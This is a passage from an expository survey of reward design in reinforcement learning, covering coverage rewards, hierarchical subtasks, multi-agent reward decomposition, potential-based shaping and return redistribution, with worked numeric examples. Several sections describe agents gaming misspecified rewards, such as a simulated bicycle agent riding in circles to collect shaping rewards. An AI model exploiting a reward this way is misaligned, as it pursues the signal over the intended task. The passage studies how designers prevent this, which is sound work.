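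Zahavy and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other trains the policy. If both use suitable algorithms, the gap to the optimum after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds. The same game covers imitation, where the reward favours states that an expert visits more often than the agent does. It also covers limits on averages, such as the courier firm's limit on fines, where the reward player adjusts the penalty for each fine.

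### Rewards for sets of states

When the designer judges coverage within each run, a history-dependent reward exists, but it can need an enormous amount of memory. A grid of 400 cells has about 10¹²⁰ possible sets of visited cells. De Santi and colleagues avoid this memory requirement by using a sequence of approximate rewards that add up over states.

Many coverage scores are submodular, meaning a state adds less to the score when the agent has already visited more states. Suppose a robot takes one photograph from X or Y and then another from Z or W. Its score is the number of different spots in the two photographs.

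| Viewpoint | Spots in view | Reward for its own spots | Reward around X-Z | Reward around X-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The method first rewards each viewpoint for all the spots it shows, and the robot chooses X and Z, which together show only three different spots. The method then lists X and Z, followed by Y and W, and rewards each viewpoint only for spots that no earlier viewpoint in the list shows. X adds three spots, Z adds none, Y adds spot 4, and W adds spot 5. The best route is now X-W, which shows all five spots. Another round of rewards, based on X-W, does not change the route.

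When nothing is random, the true score can't fall from one round to the next. The new rewards add up to the true score for the current route and to at most the true score for any other route. A route with a higher total under the new rewards than the current route therefore has a higher true score.

The guarantee for this method depends on the curvature of the score, which is the largest fraction of a state's value that can be lost when other states are already included. If every state always adds at least 70% of what it would add alone, the curvature is at most 0.3, and the first round achieves at least 70% of the best possible score. In the photograph example, X adds nothing when the robot already has the other three viewpoints, so the curvature is 1 and the guarantee falls to 0%, although the method still finds the best route.

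Other scores are supermodular, meaning that states are worth more in combination, as when certain atoms work well together in a molecule. The guarantee is much weaker for these scores, falling to about 27% of the best score at a curvature of 0.3 and disappearing above about 0.38. De Santi and colleagues also prove a hardness result for scores that combine diminishing returns with bonuses for combinations. If the bonus part has curvature k, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − k of the best score, unless P = NP. They cite a 2023 result by Prajapat and colleagues that even submodular scores are intractable to approximate within any constant factor in general.

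They ran the method 20 times on each of three tasks in a 400-cell grid: choosing where to take measurements, covering the grid while collecting useful combinations of states, and covering it while avoiding unsafe areas. On every task, it clearly beat the best policy for an additive reward, which values each state separately. On the measurement task, it came close to the best policy with full memory and performed about as well as an earlier method by Prajapat and colleagues that adjusts the policy directly. On the combinations task, one move in ten went in a random direction, so the method was no longer guaranteed to improve each round, but its final policy was still much better than the additive one. The method needs the transition probabilities and the scoring function in advance, and extending it to unknown environments remains future work.

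## Dividing an objective among subtasks or agents

A designer can also divide an objective by subtask or agent instead of by time step. A robot can earn one reward for leaving a room and another for what it does next, or each member of a team can earn its own reward. Like step rewards, these local rewards fail when the best way to do one part depends on the others.

### A room with two exits

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a long task into subtasks. The agent learns a policy for each subtask and another for choosing among them. In the version that Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, develops, the designer gives each subtask a condition for ending and a local reward for the state it ends in. Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

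- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A policy is recursively optimal if it does each subtask in the best way for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room, and every move gives a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower one. If the subtask "leave the room" gives the same reward at both doors, the robot takes the lower door and needs 3 + 6 = 9 moves, whereas the upper door would have taken 5 + 2 = 7. The robot's policy is recursively optimal, because it leaves the first room and crosses the second as quickly as possible, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

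Dietterich explains that earlier researchers hadn't noticed this problem because their subtasks had only one end state. With one door, the rest of the trip yields the same reward however the robot reached the door. The traveller's first leg also has only one end, M, but M acts like two exits because the points still available depend on the remainder.

### What has to cross the boundary

The robot chooses correctly if the reward at each door equals the value of what follows, which is −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. The upper door is then worth −5 − 2 = −7 and the lower one −3 − 6 = −9. For the traveller, the exit reward is the value of M for the remainder on arrival. The first subtask must also pass the remainder itself to the second.

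The designer rarely knows the exit values before solving the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves every subtask, updates the guesses and repeats. The method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole problem without subtasks. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the larger task's value function. The agent receives the ordinary reward at every step of the subtask. If the subtask ends while the larger task continues, the agent also receives the larger task's value at the state where the subtask ended.

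In *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, Parr (1998) prepares several policies for each room in advance, so that one of them is nearly optimal whatever the exits turn out to be worth. Solving a small top-level problem then determines which policy to use in each room. If the chosen policies violate the Bellman equation by at most ε in any state, the combined policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1 point.

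The simplest way to prepare the policies is to solve the room for every combination of exit values on a fine grid. If the values span 10 points and the grid spacing is 0.1, a room with two exits needs 10,000 policies and a room with four needs 100 million. Parr instead uses linear programming to find the exit values for which the current policies do worst, and adds a policy for those values. This can require far fewer policies. In the two-door room without discounting, for example, only the difference between the exit values matters. If no position is more than 6 moves closer to one door than to the other, 14 policies cover every case.

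Dietterich nevertheless aims for recursive optimality, because the robot can reuse a subtask that ignores what comes next. "Leave by the nearest door" is a reasonable policy wherever the goal is, but a policy trained with exit values of −2 and −6 may be wrong once the goal moves. Dietterich's programs gave a reward of 0 for ending in a desired state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This worked well on the test problems, but it was easy to make mistakes. If the subtask for the second room also counts leaving that room as success, the robot usually goes back through the nearest door, and the two subtasks then send it back and forth forever.

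### Combining behaviours or combining goals

An agent can also have several goals at the same time. Abel and Ho describe a rat that might want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the same big cheese and a small pink one. The blue cheese is to the left of the direct path to the big cheese and the pink one is to the right, so the best path for the first goal curves left and the best path for the second curves right. Abel and Ho point out that averaging these behaviours might send the rat straight to the big cheese, so it would miss both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it collects both small cheeses on the way.

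Adding up the values of separate tasks has a similar problem. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) discusses agents that learn a separate value function for each task, such as avoiding one pedestrian, and choose the action with the highest total value. Each value is correct only if the agent follows that task's policy from then on.

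For example, suppose an agent can go left for 10 points in one task, go right for 10 points in another, or wait. Going left or right ends the run. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9 in the first task, where the agent would go left next, and 9 in the second, where it would go right next. Waiting totals 18 and going left or right totals 10, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Using the lower of the two values instead of their sum doesn't help, because waiting gets 9 and moving gets 0.

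Bouton and colleagues use the sum or minimum as a first estimate and train a neural network to correct it. In this example, the correction to the sum for waiting would be −9. In tests on managing fishing boats and avoiding pedestrians, the corrected agents did better than both uncorrected agents and agents that learned the full problem from scratch.

### Two agents and an even sum

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 1 if the sum is even and 0 if it is odd.

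| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1's better action depends on agent 2's choice, so no sum of individual values can match these payoffs. For the same reason, no leg rewards can match the traveller's scores.

A monotone mix can't match these payoffs either. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the agents' individual values, and let f(Q₁, Q₂) be the team's value, where f never falls when either input rises. If Q₁(0) ≥ Q₁(1), then the team's value for (0, 1) must be at least as high as for (1, 1), although (0, 1) pays 0 and (1, 1) pays 1. If Q₁(1) ≥ Q₁(0), then the team's value for (1, 0) must be at least as high as for (0, 0), although (1, 0) pays 0 and (0, 0) pays 1.

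The sum with the smallest squared error gives all four pairs a value of 0.5, so it doesn't favour either action. Monotone mixes can fit better, with a total squared error of 2/3 instead of 1, but the best fit isn't unique. One best fit gives (0, 0) a value of 1 and the other pairs 1/3. Both agents then choose 0, and the team earns 1. Another gives (1, 0) a value of 0 and the other pairs 2/3. Agent 1 can prefer 0 while agent 2 prefers 1, in which case the team earns nothing.

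These errors can also affect earlier decisions. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-step game in which one agent first chooses between a safe state and a risky one that gives a higher reward if the agents coordinate. A sum of individual values underestimates the value of the risky state, so the agent chooses the safe one. If the risky state led to the even-sum game, its estimated value under a sum would be 0.5, and the agent would choose a guaranteed reward of 0.6 even though the team could have received 1.

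### Difference rewards

Paying every agent the team's payoff is faithful, but it makes learning hard in a large team because each agent's reward depends on what everyone else does. Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use difference rewards to reduce this noise. In one common form, agent i earns

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i)$$

where G is the team payoff, z contains all the agents' actions, and z₋ᵢ contains everyone's actions except agent i's. The second term is what the team would have earned if agent i had taken a fixed default action cᵢ. Agent i's actual choice doesn't affect this term, so any change in its action changes D and G by the same amount.

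With 0 as the default, agent 1 earns the following in the even-sum game:

| Agent 2's choice | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0 on average | 0 on average |

When agent 2's choice is fixed, agent 1 gets a higher reward for the action that makes the sum even, so the reward agrees with the team payoff. But if agent 2 chooses at random, as agents often do early in training, both actions get the same reward on average and agent 1 has no reason to prefer either. Changing the default doesn't help, because both actions have an average team payoff of 0.5 and subtracting the same amount from each leaves them equal.

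A signal appears once agent 2 begins to favour one action. If agent 2 chooses 0 in 60% of rounds, agent 1 earns 0.2 more on average by choosing 0. The signal is much weaker in larger teams. With ten agents that each choose 0 in 60% of rounds, the difference is 0.2⁹, or about one two-millionth. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022) tests a related game in which ten agents with ten actions each must all choose different ones. Random choices succeed about once in 2,800 attempts, and a multi-agent version of PPO learned no valid strategy without first training on a series of other tasks.

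Difference rewards help more when each agent's action has some effect on average but the others' actions hide it. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with teams of 100 to 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to include its faulty measuring device in a group, and the team tried to bring the group's average error close to zero. Agents rewarded with the team payoff had difficulty learning. The best difference reward subtracted the average payoff over the agent's possible actions instead of using a default. With 1,000 agents, it led to errors up to 20 times smaller than those from a simple search that kept the best group found so far.

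Difference rewards agree with the team payoff only when one agent changes its action at a time. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) use a game where the best pair of actions gives the team 11 and another pair gives 7. If only one agent switches from its action in the second pair to its action in the first, the team gets −30, so neither has a reason to switch alone. Bhustali and colleagues rewarded both agents with the team payoff instead of difference rewards, but this creates the same problem, and several algorithms settled on the pair that gives 7.

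### Value factorisation

Value factorisation learns values for each agent's actions from the team payoff. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, too many to compare one by one. The learned values should therefore produce the team's best joint action when each agent takes the action it values most, a requirement called the individual-global-max (IGM) condition. Each method makes a different assumption about which team objectives decompose in this way.

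| Method | How it combines individual values | Objectives it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Adds them | An agent's action adds the same amount whatever the others do |
| QMIX | Uses a mix that never falls when one of them rises | An agent's ranking of its actions never reverses when the others change theirs |
| QTRAN | Uses a sum that must match the team's value only at the agents' preferred actions and may be too high elsewhere | In principle, any that meets the IGM condition |

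QMIX assumes Mitten's monotonicity condition, with agents in place of steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes QTRAN as more expressive but harder to optimise. It also covers QPLEX, a more complex method that can represent every objective that meets the IGM condition.

Even that isn't enough for the even-sum game, because two pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are equally good. If agent 1 strictly prefers 0, the individual values exclude (1, 1). If both agents are indifferent, the values treat all four pairs as equally good. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for the mirror-image game, in which the team earns 1 if the agents choose differently. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all failed to fit the payoffs in tests.

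Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker IGM condition, under which the agents' preferred actions need only form one of the best joint actions. The even-sum game meets this condition if both agents prefer 0, but no monotone mix can represent its payoffs.

In many practical objectives, an agent's better choice likewise depends on what the other agent does. Suppose two agents each maintain a machine, both machines have failed, and only one has to work. Each repair costs 1, and leaving both broken costs 10. Repairing a machine is worthwhile only if the other agent doesn't repair its own. But repairing costs 1.5 on average over the other agent's two choices, while doing nothing costs 5.5. VDN therefore makes both agents repair, at a cost of 2 instead of 1. Bhustali and colleagues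 prove that QMIX has the same problem.

They also measured this effect in simulated systems of four deteriorating components, each with its own agent. On average, the algorithms that chose actions separately cost 0.3% more than a near-optimal central plan when every component had to work, and 10.3% more when one working component was enough. In the second case, the best QMIX policy cost 12.5% more than the central plan and the best VDN policy about 15% more, but both were much cheaper than a hand-designed maintenance rule.

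### Attempts to relax monotonicity

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies QMIX's assumption to teams of language-model agents. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed the assumption in *Beyond Monotonicity*, letting QMIX combine individual values in any way and training it mostly on the actions the agents currently preferred. In one game, the team earns 12 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Standard QMIX learned to avoid A, while the unrestricted version learned to have both agents choose it. The unrestricted version also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on difficult tasks in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated football.

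Hu and colleagues prove that when the mix fits all the payoffs exactly, learning moves away from individual values that lead to a suboptimal joint action. Their proof covers a single decision with one best joint action, so it doesn't apply to the even-sum game.

Tao and colleagues keep the monotone mix but apply it several times. In one example, the best payoff is 8, but high penalties nearby lead the agents to choose a pair of actions that pays 5 in the first round. The next round subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. Only the best pair still has a positive payoff, so the agents choose it. In a hunting task, eight agents had to catch prey in groups of at least two and lost points for trying alone. With a penalty of 5, agents trained by earlier methods stopped trying to catch anything, while those trained with repeated rounds still hunted successfully.

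The agents don't need to represent every payoff to choose well. Fu and colleagues prove that agents can learn to choose differently if each has its own policy and adjusts it to raise the expected team payoff. If they share one policy that chooses 1 with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. In the even-sum game, agents that share a policy can always succeed by always choosing 0.

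If the agents can communicate, they can also choose in turn. The second agent then sees the first one's choice, just as the traveller at M sees the remainder, and can always make the sum even. Fu and colleagues train such policies, which can learn several good joint strategies at once, but each agent must receive the choices of those before it.

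## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the optimum

A reward given only at the end of a run can match the objective but be hard to learn from, especially if an agent that starts by moving at random never reaches the goal. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called shaping. If the added rewards don't cancel out over a run, the agent may learn to collect them instead of doing the task.

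### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap led towards the goal.

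Klassen (2016) gives a smaller example in lecture slides on the theorem that explains this failure. An agent moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever gains a point each round trip. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 points for every move back. Each round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

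### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this fix into a general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row. By the theorem, adding F keeps the same optimal policies whatever the potentials are, and no other form of added reward does so in every environment.

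The first half follows by telescoping. Over a run of T steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the agent pays back each potential when it leaves the state where it received it. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This preserves the whole ranking of policies, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

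The second half is easiest to explain without discounting. Suppose two paths lead from X to Y, and the added rewards total 3 along the first and 1 along the second. In an environment where the second path is better by 1 point under the original reward, the agent will take the first. The added rewards avoid this in every environment only if they have the same total along all paths between the same two states. They are then differences of potentials, since the designer can define a state's potential as the total collected on the way there from some fixed state.

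Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading too much into this half. A designer who uses another form of bonus needs to know something about the environment to be sure that the bonus is safe, but the bonus isn't necessarily harmful. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies the distinction to rewards written by language models, which usually don't have the potential form. A bonus for every step can make the agent prolong the run. A one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate, but it can still draw the agent to a milestone that the best route would skip.

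When several agents learn at once, shaping preserves their Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Shaping preserves bad equilibria too, so two agents stuck on a pair of actions with a reward of 7 can remain stuck even when another pair has a reward of 11.

### Where the run stops

If a run ends, the shaped return still includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which can differ between policies. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 10 and has a potential of 0, while another gives a reward of 8 and has a potential of 5. Without discounting, the agent's return is 10 − Φ(s₀) at the first exit and 13 − Φ(s₀) at the second, so it chooses the worse one. The usual remedy, which Grześ analysed in 2017, is to give every end state a potential of zero. Without discounting, any other potential also works if all end states share it. With discounting,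 a positive shared potential favours short runs and a negative one favours long runs.

Time limits cause the same problem, because training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so the agent is no longer maximising the original return. The designer can set the potential to zero at the time limit too, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only reaching the goal is rewarded, all runs that miss it then have the same return, including one that stopped a single step short. An algorithm that compares whole runs therefore gains nothing from the shaping. The method in that paper keeps the last state's potential to speed up learning, although this may change the optimum.

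### A potential for the route problem

Suppose the traveller's state includes the running remainder, rewards are not discounted, and the traveller receives the modulo-10 score on reaching G. Let the potential be the best score still attainable, which is 9 at S, 9 at M after the 4, 8 at M after the 7, and 0 at G.

| Choice | Score received | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At S, the 4 | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
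| At S, the 7 | 0 | 8 − 9 = −1 | −1 |
| After the 4, the 5 | 9 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 |
| After the 4, the 1 | 5 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −4 |
| After the 7, the 5 | 2 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −6 |
| After the 7, the 1 | 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 |

Every correct choice now earns 0, and the traveller loses points for each mistake immediately. The worst route, 7-5, loses 1 point on the first leg and 6 on the second. Each of the four routes has a total 9 less than its score, so their order is unchanged.

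Klassen points out that using the optimal value function V* as the potential makes the new optimal value zero in every state, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. But a designer who already had V* wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice designers use approximations of V*.

Shaping with a misleading potential also preserves the optimum. If the potential at M is the running remainder, the leg of 7 at first receives a higher reward than the leg of 4, although it is the wrong choice, and the reward for the second leg corrects this. These rewards are the same as in the method of Nägele and colleagues, so their method is equivalent to giving the score as a reward at the end and shaping it with the score so far.

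A potential that depends only on the place doesn't help with choosing the first leg. If M has the same potential whatever the remainder, the 4 and the 7 receive the same shaping reward. At M, the designer subtracts the same number from the reward for either next leg, so the comparison there doesn't change either.

Shaping can't replace missing memory, even if the designer computes the potential from the remainder. When a coin toss picks the first leg and the agent can't see the remainder, the potentials in the table make the 5 yield −3 on average and the 1 yield −2. The agent therefore always takes the 1, as it would without shaping.

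### A head start for the learner

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its value estimates at zero. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts its estimates at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). Because this offset is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave the same way throughout learning, provided they choose actions by comparing estimates.

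For the traveller, using the potentials in the table is equivalent to starting the learner's estimates at 9 for both legs out of S and both legs after the 4, and at 8 for both legs after the 7. After one trip by the 7, the learner's estimate for that leg falls towards 8, so it prefers the 4 before it has completed a trip by the 4.

The equivalence applies to tables of values, but with neural networks, details that make no difference in theory can matter. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding the same constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every potential subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each ordinary step. This shifts the sum over a run equally for every policy, but it changes the rewards the network learns from. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning, and there are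 far fewer results on when it does.

### Where potentials come from

The simplest potentials estimate the remaining distance to the goal. Klassen describes experiments by Ng and colleagues on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded how many flags the agent had, and the potential rose with each one. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

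A reward machine provides a similar distance, the number of transitions left to its accepting state, where the task is complete. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends this to agents that are unsure of the machine's state by averaging the potentials of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If one state has potential 0 and another, one step from completion, has potential 1, an agent that gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 uses a potential of 0.7.

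This works well for tasks with a fixed order of stages but poorly for remainders. If legs of every length from 0 to 9 are available, a machine that must finish at remainder 9 is always one leg from success, so all unfinished states have the same potential. The designer would need to know which leg lengths are available later.

Some recent methods take the potential from a vision or language model instead. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ask a small model which of two images is closer to a goal described in words. They train a network r on the answers and set

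$$\Phi(s)=0.9\,\sigma\big(r(s)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. End states have a potential of zero. Reaching the goal pays 1, so the last step still pays at least 0.1 after the agent gives back its potential. They report faster learning in two simulated robotics environments. If the model's answers served directly as the reward, wrong answers could change what the agent learns to do. Here they should only make learning slower.

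Müller and Kudenko also keep retraining the potential as the agent explores. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this leaves the optimum unchanged if the same value of a state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. An algorithm that reuses stored experience can break this rule by updating only one of the two values, so Müller and Kudenko recompute both with the latest potential. Bahrpeyma notes that each recomputed set of rewards then preserves the optimum, but the rewards keep changing during training, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the agent learns under those changes.

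In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score camera images by progress on a task described in words, using 770 runs of 24 simulated robot tasks. On new runs, it correctly ordered more than 80% of image pairs whose true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. They then used its scores as potentials in eight of the tasks and trained agents with PPO for up to a million steps. Rewarding only success was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window, but most needed either the predicted shaping rewards or the simulator's own detailed rewards. None of the three kinds of reward was enough for the assembly task.

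Krack and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because an image shows only part of the state. That seems too pessimistic when the camera is fixed, because the state then determines the image. The potential is therefore still a function of the state and telescopes as usual. An object hidden from the camera makes the intermediate rewards less useful but doesn't change the optimum, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the episode.

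Language models can also judge progress from a record of what an agent has done. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, tested seven models on text-based household and science tasks. On average, the models correctly identified which of two records showed more progress 92.5% of the time. They placed a record at the right point on a list of milestones 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. The milestones supply the potentials. In every configuration tested, agents trained with these potentials succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for the outcome.

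However, their method deliberately gives up the guarantee. It computes the shaping rewards with γ but discounts the returns by γρ, where ρ can be less than 1, so the potentials no longer cancel. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a run that reaches a potential of 0.8 on its first step and then gets no further has a return of 0.8. Another run shows no progress until it succeeds on step 20, when it earns 1 for the success and 1 for the potential. Discounting reduces those 2 points to 0.27, so the failed run has the higher return. With ρ = 1, the successful run would have a return of 2 and the failed run 0.8. Early progress may be a good guide in household tasks, but on the route problem the 7 gives a higher running score and a worse finish than the 4.

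### Bonuses that depend on the past

Many agents receive a curiosity bonus for reaching states they have rarely seen. The bonus depends on earlier steps and usually isn't a difference of potentials, so it can distract the agent from its task. One remedy is to let the potential depend on the past. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential on the list of states visited so far. The sum still telescopes, because the shaping reward adds each history's potential at one step and subtracts it at the next.

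*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts existing bonuses into this form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and the method subtracts their total from the reward on the last step. A later method called generalized reward matching lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as all of them have been subtracted by the end of the run. With discounting, the amount subtracted must grow with the delay. At γ = 0.9, canceling a bonus of 1 two steps later requires subtracting 1/0.9², or about 1.23.

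*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when a potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers the learned value of each action by that action's potential. If two actions have true values of 9 and 8, and the designer gives them potentials of 3 and 0, their learned values are 6 and 8, so the agent has to add the potentials back before comparing the actions. Behboudian and colleagues later found that advice converted into such potentials can still change the optimal policy, and proposed reducing the advice to zero by the end of training.

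*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) instead corrects each bonus using the agent's own estimates. Suppose the agent estimates that its current policy will earn 10 in task reward and 1 in future bonuses, while one action would lead to 9 in task reward and 3 in bonuses. The action looks better because its total is 12 rather than 11, even though it is worse for the task. The method subtracts slightly more than 1 from the bonus, so the action's total falls just below the policy's. It likewise raises the bonus when an action that is good for the task would otherwise look bad. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires long exploration, this method kept the benefit of curiosity bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the corrections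 depend on the accuracy of the value estimates.

### Redistributing the final reward

Return redistribution divides the final reward among the steps that led to it, whereas shaping leaves the final reward in place and adds terms that cancel. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that redistribution keeps the optimal policies the same if the redistributed rewards in every run still add up to the original return. Their method doesn't use discounting.

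Their ideal reward for a step is how much it changes the expected final score under the agent's current policy. If the traveller sees the remainder but chooses every leg by coin toss, a first leg of 4 leads to an average score of 7 and a first leg of 7 to an average of 5, so those averages are the first rewards. After the 4, the reward is +2 for the 5 and −2 for the 1. After the 7, it is −3 for the 5 and +3 for the 1. The totals are still 9, 5, 2 and 8, and no reward is delayed. Once the traveller always picks the better leg at M, the first rewards become 9 and 8, and the rewards for the second legs match those in the table of shaped rewards.

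The agent doesn't know these averages, so RUDDER estimates them with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it. After every step, the network predicts the final score from the run so far, and the reward for that step is the change in the prediction. Because predictions are never perfect, an extra reward at the end corrects the total to match the true score. Prediction errors can therefore slow learning but can't change any run's total reward.

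Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this on a grid where only the first two moves matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. As the delay grew, RUDDER's advantage over potential-based shaping grew exponentially. They attribute this to the fact that shaping leaves the delayed reward in place. That explanation holds for the three potentials they tried, but not for every potential, since shaping with V* lets the agent choose the best action from the immediate reward alone. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 and reached higher final scores on 29. It helped most in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that it may not help when rewards come promptly.

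Bahrpeyma lists a later use of the idea, a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues that spreads the final score of a language model's answer over its tokens (the short pieces of text that make up the answer).

### Why fixed shares fail on parity

The theory behind RUDDER treats the final score as a sum of contributions from each step, where each contribution depends only on that step and the one before it. This reasonably describes a game in which each good move adds some points, but not a score that is a remainder.

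One could give each of the traveller's legs a fixed share of the score. The shares that best fit the four routes, by squared error, predict scores of 6.5 for 4-5, 7.5 for 4-1, 4.5 for 7-5 and 5.5 for 7-1. An agent that learned from these shares alone would take the 4 and then the 1, and score 5. An extra reward of +2.5 or −2.5 at the end would restore the right totals, but it would bring back a delayed reward that depends on both legs.

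An additive fit provides no useful intermediate rewards when the score depends on parity. Suppose a robot decides by coin toss at each of ten moments whether to pass its switch, and scores 1 if the number of passes is even and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows nine of the ten decisions still can't predict the score better than chance. No single decision or pair of neighbouring decisions is associated with a higher score, so the best additive fit predicts 0.5 for every run. The correction at the end then contains the whole signal, +0.5 or −0.5, and the robot is no better off than with the original reward.

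A network that tracks the count avoids the additive assumption, but it can't find an earlier signal either. Its prediction correctly stays at 0.5 through the first nine decisions and jumps to 0 or 1 at the tenth, so the only reward is +0.5 or −0.5 at the tenth decision. If the robot's state includes the parity, that one reward is enough for it to learn to pass the switch on its last decision exactly when the count is odd. Without the parity, passing and not passing each yield +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, and the robot learns nothing.

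## Rewarding the answer or the steps in language models

A language model writes a solution one token at a time, and it reads the question and everything it has written so far before choosing each token. Its state is therefore the whole history, and any score for a finished answer is a Markov reward on that state. The model can also keep a count by writing it down, so it avoids the problem of a robot that learns nothing from a reward for parity because it can't remember whether it has passed its switch an even number of times. The remaining question is whether the model can learn the right steps from a score for the finished answer.

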